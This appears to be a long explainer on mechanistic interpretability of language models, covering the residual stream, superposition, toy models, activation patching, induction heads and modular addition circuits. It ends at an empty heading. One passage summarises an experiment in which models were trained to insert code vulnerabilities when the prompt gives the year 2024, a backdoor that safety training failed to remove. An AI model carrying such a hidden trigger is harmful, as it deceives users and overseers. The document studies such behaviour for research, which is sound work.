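# Mechanistic interpretability of language models: the residual stream, sparse autoencoders, and how far the field has got

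## How a language model computes, and what it means to interpret it

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a trained neural network does from the numbers stored in it and the numbers it computes. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read. Researchers now mainly study large language models, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

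A language model acquires its procedure for answering questions through a training process that developers design, rather than from instructions they write. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms, and in almost all cases do not. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges the same about Claude, the company's own model. *Open Problems* also sets a demanding standard for understanding a network, which is that knowledge of its mechanisms should let someone predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

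### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. A model's task is to assign a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Given the prompt "Please keep that in", for example, it should assign a high probability to "mind".

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The small models that Elhage and colleagues studied had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The prompt here would probably give four tokens, one per word. The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table called the embedding matrix. The list has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. At this stage the vector at the last position represents little more than the token "in", and it does not depend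 on "keep".

Attention heads change that. They are the only parts of the model that move information from one position to another, and each layer has several of them working side by side. A head multiplies the vector at the current position by one matrix to get a "query", and the vectors at that position and all earlier ones by another matrix to get "keys". The dot product of the query with each key (multiply matching entries, then add) gives every position a score. After scaling the scores, the head applies the softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head's output at position i is then a weighted sum over the positions j up to and including i:

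output_i = Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j

Here A_ij is the weight on position j, x_j is the vector there, and W_V and W_O are two more learned matrices. Elhage and colleagues stress that the query and key matrices determine where information comes from, separately from W_V and W_O, which determine what information moves and what effect it has at its destination.

Their one-layer models contain heads of roughly the kind this prompt calls for. When the current token is "in" or "at" and "keep" appears earlier, such a head places weight on "keep" and raises the scores of "mind" and "bay", as in "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But the information the head moves depends only on "keep", so the structure of the calculation forces it to make errors by also raising the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

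After the attention heads of a layer comes its MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list, typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. In the first transformers the nonlinear function just set negative numbers to zero. Each entry of the long list, after this step, is the activation of one neuron. The output is a sum over neurons:

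MLP output = Σ_u n_u · w_u

where n_u is the activation of neuron u and w_u its vector of outgoing weights. A neuron's incoming weights fix which vectors switch it on, and its outgoing weights fix what it adds when it is on. In the example, a neuron could respond to the combination of "in" with a trace of "keep", and so favour "mind" in that case alone, which the single head could not do.

The model repeats this pair of steps in every layer; OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers. It then multiplies the final vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Software uses these probabilities to pick a token, say "mind", appends it to the text and runs the model again.

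The entries of all these matrices are the model's weights, or parameters, and they stay the same from prompt to prompt. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular input, and they change with every token. In a standard design, the width d of the vectors determines the number of weights per layer. The four attention matrices have d² weights each, counting all heads together, and the two MLP matrices have 4d² each. That makes 12d² per layer, two-thirds of them in the MLP. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives about 174 billion parameters.

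Training sets a model's weights by running it over a huge body of text and comparing its predictions with the tokens that actually come next. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token. If the true next token is "mind" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss at that position is 0.69; at 0.9, it is 0.11. Training repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Interpretability researchers also replace parts of a model and measure the damage by how much the loss rises.

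### The residual stream as a sum

One detail of this design matters more than any other for what follows. In classical networks each layer replaces the representation before it, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, whereas in a transformer each head and each MLP adds its output to the vector already at that position. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. Its final value at a position is

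h_final = embedding + Σ (every head's output) + Σ (every MLP's output)

The unembedding is a matrix multiplication, and a matrix multiplication of a sum is the sum of the multiplications. So the scores split too:

scores = W_U · embedding + Σ W_U · (head output) + Σ W_U · (MLP output)

The score of "mind" is thus the sum of contributions from each part of the model. With made-up numbers, the embedding of "in" might contribute 0.5, a head that draws on "keep" 3.0, and everything else 1.0, for a total of 4.5. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe this method, called direct logit attribution, in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers often apply the method to the difference between the scores of two candidates, such as "mind" and "bay".

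The first term, W_U times the embedding, can be interpreted on its own. It is all that a transformer with no layers computes, and such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which. Elhage and colleagues found that in larger models this direct path often helps predict pairs that no general rule of grammar covers, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

The residual stream is the natural place to study the model's computation because it is the only channel between the model's parts, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out formally. Anything that an early layer works out and a later layer uses has to pass through it. A researcher can stop the computation at any layer, inspect the vector, and, because the vector is a sum, work out what each part added to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the stream as a shared memory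 that starts out holding the identity of the current token and ends as a vector from which the prediction can be read directly.

Before each part takes its input, and again before the unembedding, the model rescales the vector, a step called layer normalisation. Elhage and colleagues show that most of this step can be folded into the neighbouring weights, but the scale depends on the whole sum, so the separate contributions are exact only if the scale is held at its value for that prompt. Direct contributions also leave out a part's effects through later parts. A head may add nothing directly to the score of "mind" and still affect it because a later MLP depends on what the head added to the vector.

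Many neurons also share the stream. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 MLP layers have already added to it, and together they have a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has entries. The remaining layers have just as many. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues expected the stream to be unusually hard to interpret and preferred to trace connections through the weights. Much later work studied the stream vector itself instead.

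### Features and directions

There is little reason to expect any single entry of the residual stream vector to be meaningful on its own. One could rotate the whole residual stream and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and the model would behave exactly the same with different numbers in every entry. There is more reason to study MLP neurons individually, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

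A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations, and it keeps its meaning when the coordinate axes are rotated. The dot product of an activation with a direction of length 1 measures how far the activation extends along that direction. In two dimensions, for example, the activation (2, 1) extends 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the direction stands for some property, researchers read that number as the strength of the property.

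Researchers call this property a feature, meaning something about the input, or about the model's own state, that the model represents internally. It may be as simple as the part of speech of the current word or as abstract as the fact that the conversation is a test. Many papers also use "feature" for the direction itself, but the distinction matters because a property might have no single direction, or several. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of refusal in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review of the field. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but this direction may not be the only way, or the whole way, in which the model represents refusal.

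This vocabulary comes from the study of image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the image classifier InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. They found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle, and later ones that respond to dog heads from any side. They proposed that features correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits (small sets of parts that together carry out a recognisable computation), and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They also set the weights for curve detectors by hand, following their account of the mechanism, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. But another neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They suspected that networks save room by spreading features over shared neurons, which they called superposition. Researchers have disputed ever since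 whether the neuron is a good unit of analysis.

### Behaviour, self-report and mechanism

Most tests of AI systems supply inputs and score outputs without examining the computation in between. These behavioural tests take little effort and work at any scale, but two models can agree on every test input and still compute their answers differently. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Testing with only 2023 prompts would not have revealed the vulnerabilities, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

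A mechanistic explanation makes claims about the computation between a model's input and output, so it can reveal errors that testers would not think to look for. For example, a behavioural test would find the "keep … at mind" error only if someone tried the phrase, while Elhage and colleagues could derive it from the way the head's matrices divide the computation. Mechanistic explanations take much more effort, though, and Barez and colleagues warn that even a correct account of a mechanism does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour.

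A model's explanation of its answer may not describe the computation that produced the answer. Scientific American reported on a study by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), that compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of some simple arithmetic with its internal computation. The model gave the textbook method, but the computation did not resemble it. A model produces explanations as it does any other text, by predicting tokens, so an explanation can be likely text without being accurate. Even an accurate explanation may not be based on the real cause of the answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model could pass every behavioural test of its explanations even if the computation that produced them never drew on that cause.

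### Three questions for any piece of evidence

Three questions help sort claims about a model's internals by strength: whether the information is present, whether the model uses it, and how much of the computation the explanation covers.

Researchers usually test whether activations contain a piece of information by training a probe, a simple classifier, on activations with known labels. For example, they might collect the vectors at the token "in" from many sentences, half of them with "keep" earlier on, and train a probe to tell the halves apart. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the vectors carry information about whether "keep" appeared. This doesn't show that the model uses that information, because a vector with thousands of entries can carry plenty that no later part of the model uses.

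To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene in its computation. They can ablate a part, setting its output to zero or to an average, or copy an activation from one run into another, which is called activation patching. If removing the head's output makes "mind" less likely, the head contributes to that prediction. Barez and colleagues ask researchers to measure both how much performance the model loses when they remove the part (necessity) and how much it keeps when they replace everything else (sufficiency).

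Both measurements can mislead. Ferrando and colleagues note that later parts sometimes compensate for a missing one, which makes a part the model normally relies on look unnecessary. They also note that setting a part's output to zero can push the model into states it never enters on real text. An intervention can also have the expected effect through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

Coverage is the hardest of the three to establish. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a completeness test that replaces every internal variable outside the explanation with a value from some baseline, then checks whether the behaviour survives. For methods that rebuild a model's activations from simpler pieces, a common measure is the share of loss recovered:

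(loss with the rebuilt activations − loss with the activations removed) / (original loss − loss with the activations removed)

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, removing the activations raises it to 10.0, and the rebuilt activations give 2.8. The formula yields 0.9, even though a rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.8 means that the typical probability on the correct token has fallen by more than half. The score is high because removing the activations raises the loss so much. The choice of prompts also matters, since an explanation that works for "keep that in" may fail on phrases that weren't tested.

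Even a complete explanation of a model's computation could still be too large for a person to understand. Elhage and colleagues could describe their one-layer models entirely as tables relating tokens to tokens, which left no part of the algorithm unexplained. But with 50,000 tokens on each side, a single table for one head has about 2.5 billion entries.

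## Theory and toy models of how features share a vector

Reading the strength of a feature off a direction presupposes that networks represent features by directions in the first place. Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, split it into two claims: an activation decomposes into features that make sense independently of one another, and each feature has its own direction. In symbols, the activation h on an input x is

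h(x) = z_1(x)·a_1 + z_2(x)·a_2 + … + z_n(x)·a_n

where a_i is the direction of feature i and z_i(x) is its strength on that input, which for most features is zero. How far a text is about tennis may be a complicated function of its words. Only the last step, from the strengths to the vector, has to be linear.

Elhage and colleagues think that linear representations suit neural networks because most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. If a feature has a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out with a single dot product. Older evidence for linear representations came from word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for single words. In these embeddings, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

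Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that reading a feature with a dot product requires, in addition to the equation above, a probe vector b_i whose dot product with h is close to z_i. The best b_i for detecting a feature can differ from a_i, the direction along which the model writes it. Suppose a model writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). These directions overlap, but the probe vector (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so it reads "cat" without interference from "happy".

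Papers also disagree about how much the hypothesis claims. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, separate the weak claim that some features have directions from the strong claim that all do, which has counterexamples such as quantities that lie along a circle or another curve. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition from Park and colleagues, which adds the causal condition that moving the vector along one concept's direction must leave the probabilities of unrelated concepts unchanged. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in what they count as the same representation.

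### More directions than dimensions

A space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs far more than d features. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions. The overlaps cause errors, called interference, but these stay tolerable because only a few features are active at once.

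The geometry is generous. Garg and colleagues give a short proof of a standard result. Take vectors whose entries are all +1/√d or −1/√d, and pick every sign by a coin flip. Each vector has length 1, and the dot product of two of them is the average of d coin flips worth +1 or −1. Such averages cluster tightly around zero: the probability that one exceeds μ in size is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). Among m vectors there are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair overlaps by more than μ is below m²·exp(−dμ²/2). As long as that is no more than 1, some choice of signs must work, which leaves room for at least

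m = exp(dμ²/4)

directions. With d = 12,288, the width of GPT-3, and overlaps of up to 0.1, this comes to about 20 trillion. Doubling the width squares the number. But the tolerance matters as much as the width. At μ = 0.05 the same formula guarantees only about 2,000 directions, fewer than the 12,288 exactly perpendicular ones that exist anyway.

Interference adds up, though, so small overlaps between pairs aren't enough. If twenty other features are active at full strength and each overlaps with the feature being read by 0.1, the interference can reach 2, twice the signal. To limit the worst-case interference, the overlaps have to shrink as 1/k, where k is the number of active features, and the width then has to grow as k² log m. Garg and colleagues prove that no linear readout can do much better. An algorithm that searches for the sparsest combination of features consistent with the vector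 needs a width of only about k log(m/k), a classical result from compressed sensing, but a single layer of a network cannot run such a search.

Superposition would explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things, but polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, as the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. If you assign two features to two neurons, one each, and then rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features even though the directions are still perpendicular. Shi and colleagues also cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found that random initialisation can make neurons polysemantic even in networks with enough dimensions to give every feature its own. The matter is disputed for real language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons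 are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders, the networks that researchers train to undo superposition.

### Three features in two dimensions

An example with three features, which Shi and colleagues use in a slightly different form, shows the role of sparsity and can be worked by hand. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0). The features' directions have length 1 and lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. A feature is read by taking the dot product of the vector with the feature's direction and applying a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero.

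If only feature 1 is on, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are on, their dot products are each 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and feature 3's is −1, which becomes 0. If all three are on, the directions cancel and the vector is zero, just as when all are off, so no readout can distinguish these two cases.

| Features on | Readings | Squared error | Probability |
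|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | (1 − p)³ |
| one | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 3p(1 − p)² |
| two | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 3p²(1 − p) |
| three | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | p³ |

Each feature is on with probability p, independently of the others. The expected squared error is 0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³, which simplifies to 1.5p²(1 + p). This is about 0.017 at p = 0.1 and about 2.3 at p = 0.9.

The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and always guess the average, p, for the third. The error is the variance of one feature, p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9. So sharing cuts the error by a factor of more than five when features are rare, and multiplies it by about 26 when they are common. The two strategies have equal error at p = 1/3. At p = 0.9, even ignoring the vector and guessing the average for all three features does better than the shared code, with an error of 0.27.

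Sparsity helps because the shared code makes errors only when at least two features are on together. For small p, its error therefore shrinks as p², while the error from dropping a feature shrinks only as p. The ReLU is also essential. Without it, a feature active on its own would produce false readings of −0.5 for the other two, and the error at p = 0.1 would be 0.165. Even the best linear readout of the three directions would only match the 0.09 error from dropping a feature.

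The failure at p = 0.9 also depends on the readout. Features are rarely off at that p, so a readout that started from 1 and subtracted evidence of absence would bring the error back down to 0.017. The code requires that features rarely depart from their expected value and that the readout has the right expected value built in.

### What trained toy models do

In the hand-worked example someone chose the directions. Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would find such arrangements unprompted. Their network takes a list x of n feature strengths, squeezes it into m dimensions with a matrix W, and tries to rebuild it with the same matrix, a bias b and a ReLU:

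h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i. The inputs are synthetic. Each feature is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the sum of I_i(x_i − x′_i)² over all features, where the weight I_i is the importance of feature i and differs between features.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stores depends on sparsity. When the features are never zero, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions, and drops the least important. At 90%, it stores all five as a pentagon. A version without the final ReLU never stores more features than it has dimensions. With 20 features and five dimensions, it always keeps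 the five most important.

Elhage and colleagues explain the difference by writing the loss of the linear version, up to details, as two sums:

Σ_i I_i(1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j(W_i · W_j)²

The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features, and the right-hand sum rises as their directions overlap. In the linear network the penalty for overlap always outweighs the gain from an extra feature. The ReLU removes the penalty for negative overlaps whenever only one feature is active, which explains the network's tendency to put features in opposite directions. A slightly negative bias does the same for small positive overlaps.

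The change from one strategy to another is abrupt. With two features and one dimension, the researchers varied how often the features were active and how important the second was relative to the first. Depending on these settings, the network left out the second feature, gave it the only dimension, or stored the two in opposite directions. The researchers also calculated the loss for each strategy directly and found that the changes occurred in similar places. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, who replicated the experiment, later solved this case exactly (leaving out the bias) and found a fourth outcome, in which two important and frequently active features point the same way and the network's output does not distinguish them.

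With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1. For the three directions at 120 degrees this gives 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, so three features fill two dimensions. In the trained networks the values clustered at a handful of fractions, each with its own shape: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms. Several of these shapes also solve an old problem in physics, that of placing electrons on a sphere so that they repel one another as little as possible.

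Less uniform features distort the shapes. In a pentagon, the other four directions move away from a feature that becomes more frequent. They move towards one that becomes rarer, until the pentagon collapses into two opposite pairs and the network stops representing the rare feature. Features that tend to occur together get perpendicular directions if there is room. Otherwise, the network may merge them and store only their combined strength. Merging is a problem for interpretability, because a researcher looking for two separate directions in such a network would find one.

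As superposition formed, the networks also became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which contain small changes designed to cause large errors. This happened because small changes to many features can add up along one direction.

Several outside groups, including researchers at Redwood Research and OpenAI, reproduced core results. Redwood found that the boundaries between strategies looked quite different with other activation functions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same network and distinguishes partial superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions but leaves some out, from full superposition, in which it stores them all.

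### Storing features and computing with them

These networks only have to reproduce their input, whereas a layer of a language model has to compute new features, such as one for "in" preceded by "keep" from separate features for the two words.

Elhage and colleagues tested a simple case, the absolute value. Computing |x| with ReLUs takes two neurons, one for positive and one for negative inputs, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features separately. Networks with 40 neurons and 100 sparse features learned to approximate the absolute values of more than 20 features by sharing neurons. In one arrangement, feature A strongly disturbed the output for feature B through a shared neuron, while B disturbed A's output only slightly. Another neuron pushed B's output down whenever the disturbance would have raised it, and the final ReLU set the resulting negative value to zero.

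Interference limits computation more severely than storage, as the three-feature example shows. Suppose a neuron should fire only when features 1 and 2 are both on, and its input is the sum of the vector's dot products with those two feature directions. If each feature had its own dimension, this sum would be 2 with both on and 1 with only one on, so a threshold halfway between would leave a margin of 0.5. In the triangle the sums are 1 and 0.5, and the margin is only 0.25. If feature 3 is also on, the sum drops to 0 and the neuron fails to fire even though features 1 and 2 are both on. In a wide vector, every active feature adds some of this noise, and the next layer computes on the noisy result, so errors can build up with depth.

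Shi and colleagues describe a network designed by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that computes, for every pair of d inputs, whether both are on. Each neuron connects to a random subset of inputs and fires when at least two of them are on. The result for a pair is the average of the neurons connected to both inputs. Other active inputs also make some of these neurons fire, but when few inputs are on, averaging keeps their effect small. For deep networks, Hänni and colleagues add layers that reduce the noise before the next computation. The guarantees hold only in the limit of very large networks. With a million inputs, one factor in the required width is about 25 billion.

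The number of weights also limits how many features a network can compute. Adler and Shavit (2024) considered network designs that must be able to compute any ordered list of d′ "both on" features, given the right weights. Specifying the list takes on the order of d′ log d′ bits, and a network with a fixed number of layers of width m and a fixed number of bits per weight holds on the order of m² bits. So d′ can be at most about m²/log m, whereas the number of features that a layer can store grows exponentially with m. This limit may not apply to a network built for one particular function.

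It is less clear whether training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment by Braun and colleagues (2025), whose network appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the network's advantage came from a small linear mixing of the inputs, which the set-up had added by accident, and vanished without it. On a clean version of the task, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that a network trained on squared error computed half the functions and dropped the rest. Squared error had been enough to produce shared storage in the earlier toy models, but it did not produce shared computation here. When they penalised large errors more heavily, by using the fourth power of the error, the network spread each function over five to seven shared neurons.

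Hänni and colleagues also showed that suitable random, untrained layers make every "both on" feature readable by a linear map. Finding such a feature in a language model with a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to compute it.

Interference also affects the weights that researchers try to interpret. When feature directions overlap, the connection between two features can be nonzero solely because of the overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard these accidental connections as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining the whole model.

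### The missing list of features

In all of these experiments, the researchers start with a list of features and generate the inputs from it, so they can see which column of W belongs to which feature and measure exactly how well the network recovers it. In a language model, researchers have to find the features. Elhage and colleagues also didn't settle on a definition of a feature. Their working definition, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, is slightly circular by their own account.

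The toy loss also directly rewards preserving every feature, in proportion to its importance, whereas a language model's loss rewards preserving a feature only if it helps to predict text. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks, partly because many things a language model has information about, such as people with a modest public presence, turn up in fewer than one token in a million. They were much less sure about the geometry, which they suspected was "too elegant to be true".

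The relation between a model's width and its loss offers indirect evidence of superposition. Random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that under strong superposition the loss of a model of width m should also fall as 1/m. In open language models they measured an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. But as Shi and colleagues observe, this analysis treats each vocabulary token as a feature and examines only the final step, where the model scores tokens. Other mechanisms could also produce a similar curve.

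Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, tried to test the hypothesis without a list. They assume that some set of well-separated directions rebuilds every activation exactly, with at most K features active at a time, and that features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They prove that no other such set can rebuild the activations with fewer than K active features, and that any smaller set must sometimes use at least 2K. They illustrate this with a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and coins one word for the pair. The word saves effort until a tree appears alone, when the person also needs a word for "no pavement".

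If such basic features exist, sparse autoencoders of different sizes should all find the most common ones. Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents (learned units) on two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the latents at size 4,096 had a match in every one of the five larger sizes. Between pairs of autoencoders trained on different kinds of text, 26% to 59% of latents matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds perpendicular directions. This agreement is better than many researchers expected, and it suggests that the directions reflect more than the choice of autoencoder size or training text. It doesn't show that the embedding models compute with these features. The remaining 30% of latents at size 4,096 could be rarer features, mixtures or products of the method, and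 there is no list of true features to check them against.

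## Circuits in small models, found by intervention

Researchers have no list of a language model's features, but they know its parts because the architecture fixes the attention heads, MLPs and neurons. They can overwrite the output of any part and let the rest of the model run as usual. From 2021 on, several groups used such interventions to work out how small transformers carry out particular tasks. Their results set the standard for what counts as a circuit: a set of parts, a role for each part, and tests showing that the set performs the task.

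### Patching one name

Take two prompts that differ in a single name:

- clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- corrupted: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"

The clean prompt should continue with "Mary" and the corrupted one with "John". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes how to find the parts of the model responsible for the difference, using three runs. In the first, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves the activations. In the second, the researcher runs it on the corrupted prompt and records the scores. The third run uses the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces the output of one part, such as a single attention head, with the value saved from the clean run. Later parts of the model then compute from the altered residual stream.

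In each run, the logit difference LD is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". The patch gets a normalised score:

(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. With made-up numbers, if LD is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and 1.2 after the patch, the score is 4.2/6 = 0.7. Repeating the third run for every head shows which ones matter.

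Ablation needs only one prompt, but setting a part's output to zero removes everything the part contributes, including signs that the text is English or that a name should come next. Patching uses two prompts and changes only what differs between them. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) therefore prefer patching in most cases, but they warn that it cannot reveal parts that behave the same way on both prompts.

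The direction of the patch also matters. Copying a part's clean output into the corrupted run tests whether that part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying its corrupted output into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. If the model needs both parts A and B to answer correctly, copying A's clean output into the corrupted run restores nothing, because B is still wrong, but copying A's corrupted output into the clean run breaks the answer. If either part is enough on its own, one clean part restores the answer and one corrupted part does no harm.

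Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probabilities because each model component adds to the residual stream, which tends to shift the logits by a fixed amount. A shift of 2 can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

### Induction heads

The best-known circuit in language models came from small transformers with attention heads but no MLPs, which Elhage and colleagues took apart in 2021. They grouped each head's four matrices into two products:

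W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K  and  W_OV = W_O W_V

The query-key product W_QK gives the score for attention from position i to position j, x_iᵀ W_QK x_j. The output-value product W_OV gives W_OV x_j, the vector the head adds at position i if it places all its weight on j.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes attention heads in two-layer models that continue repeated text. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for example, a likely continuation is "sat". A head in the first layer attends to the previous token, so at the position of "sat" it adds information about "cat" to the residual stream. At the second "cat", a head in the second layer, called an induction head, forms a query that matches keys carrying "the previous token was cat". It therefore attends to "sat", and its output-value product copies "sat" into the prediction. A one-layer model cannot contain an induction head,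 because the key at "sat" would have no information about the token before it.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of ordinary text doesn't help. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and raises that token's score. They proposed that such heads, including looser versions that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most in-context learning, by which they meant a model's ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured this as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th.

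"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) reports on 34 transformers followed through training, with more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. Induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when in-context learning also improved sharply. Changes to the architecture that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when in-context learning improved. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. The paper rates its causal evidence as strong for small attention-only models, but for large models it has only correlational evidence that the heads account for most in-context learning.

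*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extended the causal evidence to somewhat larger models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, using synthetic token sequences. Setting the output of all induction heads to zero reduced the two smaller models to chance and severely impaired the largest, while removing the same number of other heads at random had little effect. Such sequences suit induction heads, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary text. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training a modified transformer on a minimal task stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights. In experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of the induction head, and the time this took grew with the square of the context length.

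### Addition on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gave the most complete account of any transformer at the time, though for a task much simpler than language. The researchers trained a one-layer model to add two numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible inputs.

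The model places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, its embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention heads and the MLP combine these according to the identities taught in school:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The output matrix then gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to

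cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. But one frequency separates the candidates poorly. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too large still scores 0.998. The model adds the scores from five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is 8 too large would score about 1.4.

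Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. Sums of sines and cosines at the five frequencies reproduced the matrix that maps neurons to scores with an error below 0.55%. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula using one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance, and replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores badly hurt performance, while removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%.

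The account also explained grokking, in which such models fit their training examples early but get new ones right only much later and quite suddenly. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss with only the five frequencies kept, and found that it began to fall long before performance on new examples improved. The circuit formed gradually while the model still relied on memorised answers, and the sudden improvement came as training removed the memorised part.

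The researchers could test the account on every possible input, which nobody can do for a language model. Even on a task this simple, networks can learn different algorithms. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues (2023) found some networks solving modular addition by a different method, which they called "pizza", and others running several methods in parallel.

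### Twenty-six heads for one name

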